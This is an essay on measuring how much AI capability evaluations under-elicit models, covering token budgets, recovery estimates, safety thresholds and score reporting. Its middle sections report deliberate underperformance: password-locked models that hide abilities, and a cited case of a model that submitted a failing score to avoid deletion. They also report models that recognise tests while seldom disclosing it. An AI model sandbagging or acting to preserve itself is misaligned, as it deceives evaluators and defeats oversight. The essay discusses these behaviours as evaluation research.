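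Sometimes a setup that should be better makes no measurable difference. In February, METR (2026) checked whether its own general-purpose software was holding models back, as sceptics suspected. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. It compared time horizons, where a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than METR's software in 50.7 percent of the samples, or about half. Codex did so in only 14.5 percent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code hardly changed the result.

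A gap can be real without being statistically significant, as the chemists found with recovery. In January, METR (2026) put Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparing two setups on the same tasks is more precise than that, because task difficulty is the same for both, but it could still miss a moderate gap.

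### Gaps that later tests revealed

AISI has re-scored models on its own hacking tasks and found that its earlier figures were much too low. It originally allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, and from those results it estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. (AISI's horizon is stricter than METR's because the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time.) With 50 million tokens, the frontier horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and one recent model's horizon rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

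The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite, as AISI described it, takes a person 12 hours. Still, the larger budget clearly improves results, and helps newer models more than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the upward trend is about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget.

A standing correction is hard to justify because the gap can change with each new model. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, explains that extra budget rarely changed results until recently, because models lost track of what they were doing and plateaued. A gap of about zero was a reasonable assumption then. From November 2025, new models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A laboratory can recalibrate an instrument that drifts and keep using it, but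 evaluators in effect get a new instrument with every new model.

The re-tests also underestimate the gap, because they measure it against scores that were still rising. On McFadyen and colleagues' hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau across seven models in two simulated attacks.

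### What the estimate costs

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average price, five runs of each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen et al. used would cost about $3,550 per model. That cost is not a serious reason for a developer or a government institute to leave a gap unmeasured.

The last few points require much larger token budgets. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. In its example, a model that scores 5 percent with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 5.4 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens per task, and 5.4 more would require 200 million. AISI reports that one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on a test in which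 models rebuild existing software from scratch. Other kinds of elicitation also require human work. METR used 8,947 human ratings to train the model that chose between actions in its 2024 study.

The factory in Phillips and colleagues' example could measure its machine's bias once and apply the result to thousands of parts. An evaluator who measures the elicitation gap by re-testing a model with a better setup already has the better score and doesn't need the correction. A correction is therefore useful only for models and tasks that nobody has re-tested, and the evidence from Cybench is discouraging for those cases.

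A sensible compromise is to continue a random sample of the attempts that the token limit cut off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 30 of 100 tasks and the limit cuts off 40 of its 70 failed attempts. The evaluators continue 20 of those 40, chosen at random, and the model completes 5. They can then expect about 10 successes from all 40 and correct the score from 30 to 40, with a standard uncertainty of about 3 points from the sampling. They have to continue the old attempts rather than start new ones, because a fresh attempt can succeed through luck alone. This correction uses data from the same model and test as the original score, and takes about half the compute of continuing all 40 attempts. AISI is working on a related problem, how to forecast a model's score at a large budget from runs with smaller budgets.

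### Planted abilities

Testing a model with two setups shows how much the better one gained, but not how much it still missed. AI researchers can estimate what it misses with their own version of spiking, in which they train a model to have an ability that ordinary tests don't reveal.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to bring the ability back without using the password. The score with the password showed what there was to find, so one can work out a recovery much as a chemist would:

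R = (score after elicitation − score before) / (score with the password − score before)

Their usual method was further training on examples of good answers. A single example often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. On a fourth task, explaining mistakes in code, the models never regained the level they reached with the password, however many examples they saw.

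Recovery was lower when the examples came from a weaker model. This is a problem because evaluators testing for abilities beyond those of any human expert may have no good examples to offer. Greenblatt et al. also tried rewarding correct answers without giving the models any examples. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked much less well for mathematics, where the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

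In principle, evaluators could use such a recovery to correct a real score. Suppose a model scores 30 in an ordinary test and 42 after further training, and the same training recovers 80 percent of planted abilities. If it also recovers 80 percent of the model's natural hidden ability, the hidden part is 12/0.8 = 15 points and the corrected score is 45. If it recovers only half, the hidden part is 24 points and the corrected score is 54. A threshold of 50 falls between these two scores, so the verdict would depend on whether training recovers natural abilities as fully as planted ones.

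If planted abilities are easier to bring out than natural ones, like the pesticide added to the spinach, the correction is too small but in the right direction. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to expect planted abilities to be easier to bring out. They had trained the models to be good at the task shortly before hiding the ability, which may have left it easy to recover. The lock may also be a simple rule, "if no password, do badly", that a little training can undo. In an experiment with very small models, those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned it afterwards.

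Later researchers share this worry. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that hold back for reasons of their own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more bluntly that if an ability is trivial to elicit, a method's success in eliciting it shows only that the ability was poorly hidden.

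But planted abilities could also be harder to draw out than natural ones. Many ordinary failures have simple causes, such as missing tools or instructions that the software cut short, and nobody has trained the model to keep failing. In the 2026 study, researchers deliberately built models that keep withholding knowledge under prompting and further training. A method's recovery on such a model will be low, by an amount that depends on how much effort went into hiding the ability. Unlike a chemist's spike, a planted ability has no standard form, so two research groups could get very different recoveries with the same elicitation method.

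Metrologists would want to settle this with a reference material, but no one can certify that a model can do 60 tasks out of 100 and no more. The password doesn't solve this, because it shows only what a model can do with the password, and a better prompt might elicit more. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability when there might always be a prompt that nobody has found. The data are also limited, since *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used ten models and one team of investigators, too few for any numerical guarantee.

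### Models that recognise a test

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In 96 percent of runs in an AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That test examined the model's behaviour rather than its ability, and a model that considers whether it is being evaluated does not necessarily perform worse.

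IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

If a model holds back in every test, testing it twice won't reveal this. Suppose a model could complete 60 tasks with the best tools but always deliberately fails 10 of them. It scores 42 with ordinary tools and 50 with the best ones, so the evaluators measure a gap of 8 points when the real gap is 18. The 10 points are missing from both scores and cancel in the difference, as the kitchen scale's bias did for the loaf, but here they are part of what the evaluators are trying to measure.

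The effect could also differ between models. According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time in AISI's testing, up from 72 percent for the previous model, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Those figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which complains that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

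That complaint is fair, because the rate at which a model recognises tests doesn't show how many points to correct its score by. If Mythos 5.2 recognises more tests than Opus 5.5 but tries equally hard on every test, its greater awareness doesn't affect the elicitation gap. Until someone measures how awareness affects scores, evaluators have no basis for a correction, though they do have a reason to distrust one they estimated on an earlier model.

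### Correcting a score of 42

Suppose a model scores 42 on a test of 100 tasks, with a standard uncertainty of 2 from repeated runs, and the threshold for extra safeguards is 50. With a coverage factor of 2, the uncorrected interval runs from 38 to 46, below the threshold. The evaluators suspect under-elicitation but haven't measured it.

They can treat the gap as the GUM treats the excess in a titration. If the evaluators judge that the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, they add the average, 10, and include its variance:

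corrected score = 42 + 20/2 = 52

u = √(2² + 20²/12) = √(4 + 33.3) = 6.1

They report 52 ± 12.2, and the best estimate is now above the threshold. If they think the gap can't be more than 10 points, the same steps give 47 ± 7.0, which is below it. They might also accept 20 as the limit but think small gaps more likely than large ones, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 20. The average gap is then 20/3, or 6.7 points:

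| Judgement about the gap | Result | Interval | Chance that the model's real ability is 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 42 ± 4 | 38 to 46 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 0 to 10, all equally likely | 47 ± 7.0 | 40 to 54 | 22% |
| 0 to 20, small gaps more likely | 48.7 ± 10.2 | 38.5 to 58.9 | 37% |
| 0 to 20, all equally likely | 52 ± 12.2 | 39.8 to 64.2 | 60% |

The obvious objection is that the result moves by 10 points depending on what the evaluators believe, even though the model did the same thing in every row. The choice of distribution changed the chemist's answer by a third of the standard uncertainty, but here it decides which side of the threshold the best estimate is on. A developer who wants to avoid safeguards can choose a limit of 10, a critic can choose 20, and neither can prove the other wrong. Eli and Joel warned that their early attempt to forecast gains from better elicitation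 contained a lot of guesswork.

The top of the scale is the only limit on the gap that needs no judgement. The model failed 58 tasks, so the gap can't be more than 58 points. Treating every gap from 0 to 58 as equally likely gives a corrected score of 71 ± 34, which is an absurd estimate. In that case, there is no good answer to Pavese's objection to using the middle of a range that only reflects ignorance.

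But evaluators can often do better than that by counting the failed attempts that the token limit cut off. If the limit stopped the model on 20 of the 58 failed tasks, and the model finished the other 38 with wrong answers, letting it run longer could add at most 20 points. Evaluators can defend that upper bound, just as the chemist can defend one based on the size of a drop. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, which already used large token budgets, more than a third of the failures on TerminalBench had run out of tokens, compared with less than 10 percent on the other four benchmarks.

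Such a limit covers only one cause of under-elicitation. Better tools might have helped with some of the 38 tasks that the model finished and got wrong, and a model that was holding back would probably have finished its tasks too. The evaluators would have to state which causes their correction covers.

The counterargument is that leaving the score uncorrected also makes an assumption about the gap. Anyone who compares 42 ± 4 with 50 and declares the model safe is assuming that the gap is zero, a value the evaluators have reason to think is wrong. With no gap, the chance that the model is really at or above 50 is about 1 in 30,000, but with a gap of up to 10 points it is more than 1 in 5. Evaluators can avoid the assumption by reporting "at least 42", but then they can't say that the model is below 50.

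The dispute over the largest possible gap may affect the score more than the decision. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance of danger exceeds 10 percent. If all gaps up to the limit are equally likely, that means using safeguards whenever the limit is more than about 8 points. The developer who puts the limit at 10 points and the critic who puts it at 20 therefore disagree about the score, but both should want the safeguards.

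If the two mistakes are equally serious, the decision changes at a largest gap of 16 points, so the disagreement between 10 and 20 points matters a lot. It would then be better to let a sample of the 20 interrupted attempts continue, which might cost a few hundred dollars at AISI's prices.

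## Does the score define its own quantity, and were thresholds set on raw scores?

Evaluators need to estimate an elicitation gap only if a score should measure something beyond performance on the test itself. Developers often publish scores with the test conditions attached, which suggests that the scores measure only performance under those conditions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam "with tools". It also reports a score of 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, at "high effort", a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a task.

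One can read such scores as empirical results, like the amount of lead that a prescribed acid leaches from soil. Fable 5.2's scores with and without tools are then different quantities. If someone builds better tools and gets 80 percent, that figure belongs to a new quantity and doesn't make 74.2 percent wrong, so under-elicitation is not an error on this reading.

Some people want to know how well a model performs at a particular effort setting. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at High effort and $44.70 at Max on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. The Max score was lower than the score at the cheaper Xhigh setting. If a company plans to run the model at High, correcting the score to the best the model could ever do would mislead it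 about the performance it would get.

The scoring rule is also part of the definition of the quantity being measured. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, has two scoring rules that rank two models differently, and neither ranking is a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly beats Fable 5.2, by 1,800 points to 1,785, when judges compare their work head to head, but Fable more often meets the written requirements.

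Even on the empirical reading, evaluators can get a score wrong. If the published procedure allows a million tokens per task, a model that needed two million is correctly marked as failing. But if a software fault cuts off the instructions, the evaluators, like the laboratory that heated its acid to the wrong temperature, haven't followed the procedure, and the score is too low even by its standard.

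Metrologists also accept an empirical quantity only if its procedure is documented and widely used, and AI tests often don't meet that standard. For example, "xhigh" is a setting on one company's product and has no exact equivalent elsewhere. According to Franzen, developers used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, so the scores they report under that name come from different procedures.

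### What the thresholds describe

A manufacturer who must pass a leaching test cares about the test result itself. The empirical reading would justify leaving a score uncorrected only if developers' safety policies were about test scores in the same way, and the policies' wording shows that they mostly aren't.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the thresholds as AI capability levels "which would pose severe risk". Anthropic sets one where "a well-resourced team could, using the model, accomplish" work on a novel biological or chemical weapon that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking includes finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines its critical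 levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need for them.

None of these definitions contains a test score. OpenAI sets numerical levels for its automated tests, but it calls the tests "proxies" and makes its final decision on all the available evidence. It wants the tests to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, so it uses the highest settings, the best tools it has and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If the score defined its own quantity, a weak setup would be as correct as a strong one, and OpenAI would have no reason to test this way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds provisions on elicitation in seven developers' policies.

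A score of 50 at medium effort can therefore be correct for medium effort and still understate the capability the threshold concerns. Google DeepMind gives a practical reason to expect this: other people may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than it puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does. It may therefore judge the risk there partly from how much its models speed up its own work.

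Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways, and under-elicitation matters differently for each. The first is that its models "would be able to" replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A poorly elicited test could miss that ability. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If Anthropic's staff use a model badly and it doesn't speed up their work, the observed rate hasn't doubled and needs no correction. Elicitation still matters for the expected rate, because staff may learn to use the model better.

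Anthropic clarified this second quantity in April 2026. It explained that its earlier wording could have meant doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and that it meant the former. The two can differ a lot, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods normally combine to give a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the rate would give two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain.

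### Does the test measure the ability?

Even a perfectly elicited score may not measure what a threshold describes. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to. The question first arose for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* distinguishes several kinds of evidence for construct validity, including whether the tasks cover every important part of the phenomenon and whether the results agree with those of similar tests.

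Hacking benchmarks have poor coverage. An attacker has to find a weakness in a system and then build an exploit, a way of using that weakness to break in. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen such benchmarks in June 2026 and found that they mostly measured how well models build exploits. Better elicitation would give a more accurate estimate of that skill, but not of how well a model finds weaknesses.

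A score can also disagree with other measures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so the index would not have predicted this gap.

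This error can run in the opposite direction to under-elicitation. If a benchmark overstates a model's ability at real work, raising the score to allow for weak elicitation moves it further from what an employer wants to know. The corrected score may still be a good estimate of the best benchmark score, but evaluators need a separate argument to infer from it how well the model does real work.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as something nobody can measure directly, and infers it from how scores on different tests vary together. The simplest model of this kind is

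score on a test = λ × ability + error

Here λ is how strongly a test depends on the ability, and each test has its own λ and its own error. If four mathematics benchmarks all depend on mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Scores on these benchmarks should agree less closely with scores on tests of something unrelated.

This method can show that several benchmarks measure the same thing, but it cannot detect under-elicitation that affects all of them. Suppose weak tools lower a model's score on all four benchmarks in proportion to λ. The scores still agree, so the whole loss appears in the result as lower ability. Adding more benchmarks run with the same weak tools does not correct this bias.

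Better elicitation also can't help when a test is too easy. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, but couldn't find one and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. An evaluator can't adjust a score on such a test beyond 100 percent, even if the threshold lies beyond what the test covers.

### Where the cut-offs come from

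A food inspector can leave a result uncorrected if the legal limit has the same bias. This argument applies to AI only if the cut-off came from earlier models' raw scores and those scores had the same bias.

Some thresholds use earlier models as the baseline. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If tests have always missed the same amount of ability, the error affects both sides of these comparisons equally.

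If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the dangerous level, Google DeepMind may change the alert threshold. The new threshold then depends partly on that model's results in the company's own tests, so it also reflects whatever those tests missed.

Other cut-offs are based on human performance. Anthropic used to test models against "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", and it still compares them with its research staff. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is help equivalent to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A token limit lowers the model's score but doesn't slow down the expert, so it biases only the model's side of the comparison. People can also underperform in a test, for example if they have to use unfamiliar software, but there is no reason for their shortfall to equal the model's.

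The thresholds for weapons and hacking are based on a judgement of harm, so they don't share any benchmark's bias. The token limit an evaluator chose doesn't affect what a team could do with a model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers, and describes its effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. The claim about trends compares models with each other. Unadjusted scores might be enough to support it if the measurement bias has been steady, but they can't support the comparison with people in the same way.

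Some tests have no numerical threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's biology tests, in which teams wrote research plans with Mythos 5.2's help. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but complains that nobody knows what result would have reached it. Without a cut-off based on raw results, the convention argument does not apply. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model. Since the threshold concerns what a team could do, Anthropic has reason to allow for those problems.

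### When elicitation improves and the cut-off doesn't move

An invented example shows why the source of a cut-off matters. A test has 100 tasks. The old setup misses 10 that a model could do, and a new setup misses only 2. Two developers use the test but set their cut-offs differently:

- One found that an earlier model had helped attackers. That model had scored 45 with the old setup, so the developer requires safeguards from 45 upwards.
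- The other found that human professionals complete 55 of the tasks, so it requires safeguards from 55 upwards.

The earlier model could really do 55 tasks, so both developers want to catch models at that level. They each test one model that can do 53 and one that can do 57:

| Setup | Tasks the model can do | Score | Cut-off of 45, from an earlier model | Cut-off of 55, from professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
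| Old | 53 | 43 | No safeguards (right) | No safeguards (right) |
| Old | 57 | 47 | Safeguards (right) | No safeguards (wrong) |
| New | 53 | 51 | Safeguards (wrong) | No safeguards (right) |
| New | 57 | 55 | Safeguards (right) | Safeguards (right) |

The first developer's cut-off, based on the earlier model, works with the old setup because it has the same bias as the scores. Better elicitation then causes a false alarm, just as a better laboratory method made the dried fruit fail. The second developer's cut-off, based on professionals, misses a dangerous model until elicitation improves. Leaving scores unadjusted is therefore reasonable for the first developer only while it keeps the old setup, and was wrong for the second developer from the start.

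The first developer can fix the problem by retesting the earlier model. With the new setup, that model scores 53, and a cut-off of 53 gives the right verdict for both new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview updates previous models' scores, as this fix requires. But developers can't safely assume that a new setup helps older and newer models equally unless someone has checked. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget helped newer models more than older ones. If the earlier model had gained only 3 points from the new setup, it would score 48, and a cut-off of 48 would still cause the false alarm.

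### Comparing one model with another

People who use raw scores often care only about which of two models is better. Let A and B be the scores that two models could get, and g(A) and g(B) their elicitation gaps. The difference between their raw scores is

(A − g(A)) − (B − g(B)) = (A − B) − (g(A) − g(B))

The comparison is wrong by the difference between the gaps, so equal gaps cancel, as the kitchen scale's error did when the cook weighed a loaf before and after baking.

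The same spending limit can lower two models' scores by different amounts. When researchers raised the limit on a set of hacking challenges, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points and GPT-5.5 gained 2.6. The comparison at the lower limit was therefore 16.2 points less favourable to Claude than the one at the higher limit.

Adding the average gain from a larger token budget to both models' scores doesn't change the difference between them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across models. For two models picked at random, the difference between their gains has a standard deviation of √2 × 10.4, or about 15 points, so a ten-point lead at the ordinary budget could easily disappear at the larger one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the standard deviation was 0.3, the same calculation gives 0.4 points, so ranking models by their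 raw scores is safe as far as the token budget is concerned.

Published comparisons don't always use the same settings either. In Anthropic's comparison on FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent at Xhigh effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1 percent at Medium. Franzen reports both settings, but a reader can't tell how much of the 8-point lead comes from the model rather than the effort setting.

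Models can use different amounts of effort on the same test. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 65, on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine sets of tests. But Fable generated 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for competing systems, and took an average of 45 minutes per task. A user who needs answers within five minutes might find a different model best.

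An equal setup could mean giving all models the same number of tokens, the same amount of money, or whatever each one needs to do its best. A company with a fixed budget might want to compare models at equal cost. Someone assessing a threat from attackers wants to compare each model at its best, and unequal gaps between measured and best performance affect that comparison most.

### Measuring progress over time

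A trend depends on differences between scores, so a constant gap between measured and true scores doesn't affect its slope. Suppose the true score on a capability index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. If every measured score is 5 points too low, the measured rises are still 10 and 20. But if the gap grows from 5 points to 10 during the second year, that year's measured rise is 15, and the yearly rise appears to have grown by half when it actually doubled.

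This matters for Anthropic's threshold. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes how Anthropic looks for acceleration. Anthropic uses hundreds of benchmarks to put models on a common scale, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier slope. A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before.

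AISI found that a larger token budget made the recent trend in its hacking tests about 60 percent steeper. Suppose Anthropic used small budgets and measured a ratio of 1.3 between the recent and earlier slopes of its index, and that larger budgets would also make the recent slope 60 percent steeper without changing the earlier one. The ratio would then be 1.3 × 1.6, or about 2.1, so whether progress had doubled would depend on the token budget.

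The choice of where the two lines meet may be a larger problem than elicitation. *Section 2* of the same notes gives ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3 for Mythos Preview, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose as that point. That choice alone changes the ratio by a factor of 2.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

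METR based that estimate on more than a comparison of raw scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. For its earlier assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had used scores on 212 benchmarks, as well as a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

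According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and how quickly it was advancing overall, not on what current models had shown. The day before, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A tradition of comparing raw scores with raw scores is not enough to make such a forecast, which requires an estimate of what future models will be able to do with good elicitation.

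### What raw scores are good for

A practical advantage of raw scores over adjusted ones is that other people can check them. Anyone with the FrontierCode tasks and access to Fable 5.2 can run it at Xhigh effort and see whether they also get about 49 percent. Nobody can check whether a gap is "between 0 and 20 points" by running the model again. For the model that scored 42, different assumptions about the gap gave adjusted scores from 42 to 52. A developer could assume a small gap when testing for dangerous abilities and a large one when advertising the same model.

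Raw scores also stay useful longer. If researchers find in two years that a certain token limit lowered models' scores by 8 points, they can adjust today's raw scores, provided the evaluators recorded their settings. If the evaluators published only an adjusted score, nobody can undo the adjustment when it becomes outdated.

These are good reasons to publish the raw score, but they don't show that it is the right number to compare with every threshold, because a reproducible result can still be too low. Developers can also manipulate raw scores, because they choose the settings. A developer who wanted a low score on a hacking test could allow few tokens, disclose the limit and report a figure that anyone could reproduce. Outsiders can't reproduce every raw score, since most of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's version of the capabilities index are internal.

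Evaluators can keep the advantages of a raw score by publishing it together with the estimated gap and the adjusted score. OpenAI already comes close to this when it gives one score that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes. For the invented model that completed 30 of 100 tasks before its evaluators continued some of the interrupted attempts, a report could look like this:

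| What the evaluators publish | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 30, with the model version, tools, effort and token limit |
| Estimated gap | 10 ± 6 points, from continuing a random sample of interrupted attempts |
| Adjusted score | 40 ± 6 |
| Causes covered | Token limit only |

The uncertainties use k = 2 and cover only the sampling of attempts. Readers can start from 30 to compare the model with an older one tested the same way, or from 40 to judge whether it matches human professionals. They can also see that the 40 isn't corrected for weak tools or deliberate underperformance by the model.

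People may quote whichever number suits them. A developer with a cut-off of 35 could point to the 30 and release the model, while a critic could point to the 40. Developers can prevent this by deciding before the test which score each cut-off applies to. If the 35 came from an earlier model tested with the same token limit, and the larger limit would have helped both models equally, the developer should use the raw score. If the 35 came from human performance, the developer should use the adjusted score. If nobody recorded where the 35 came from, the developer has to find out or set a new cut-off, as a food regulator would.
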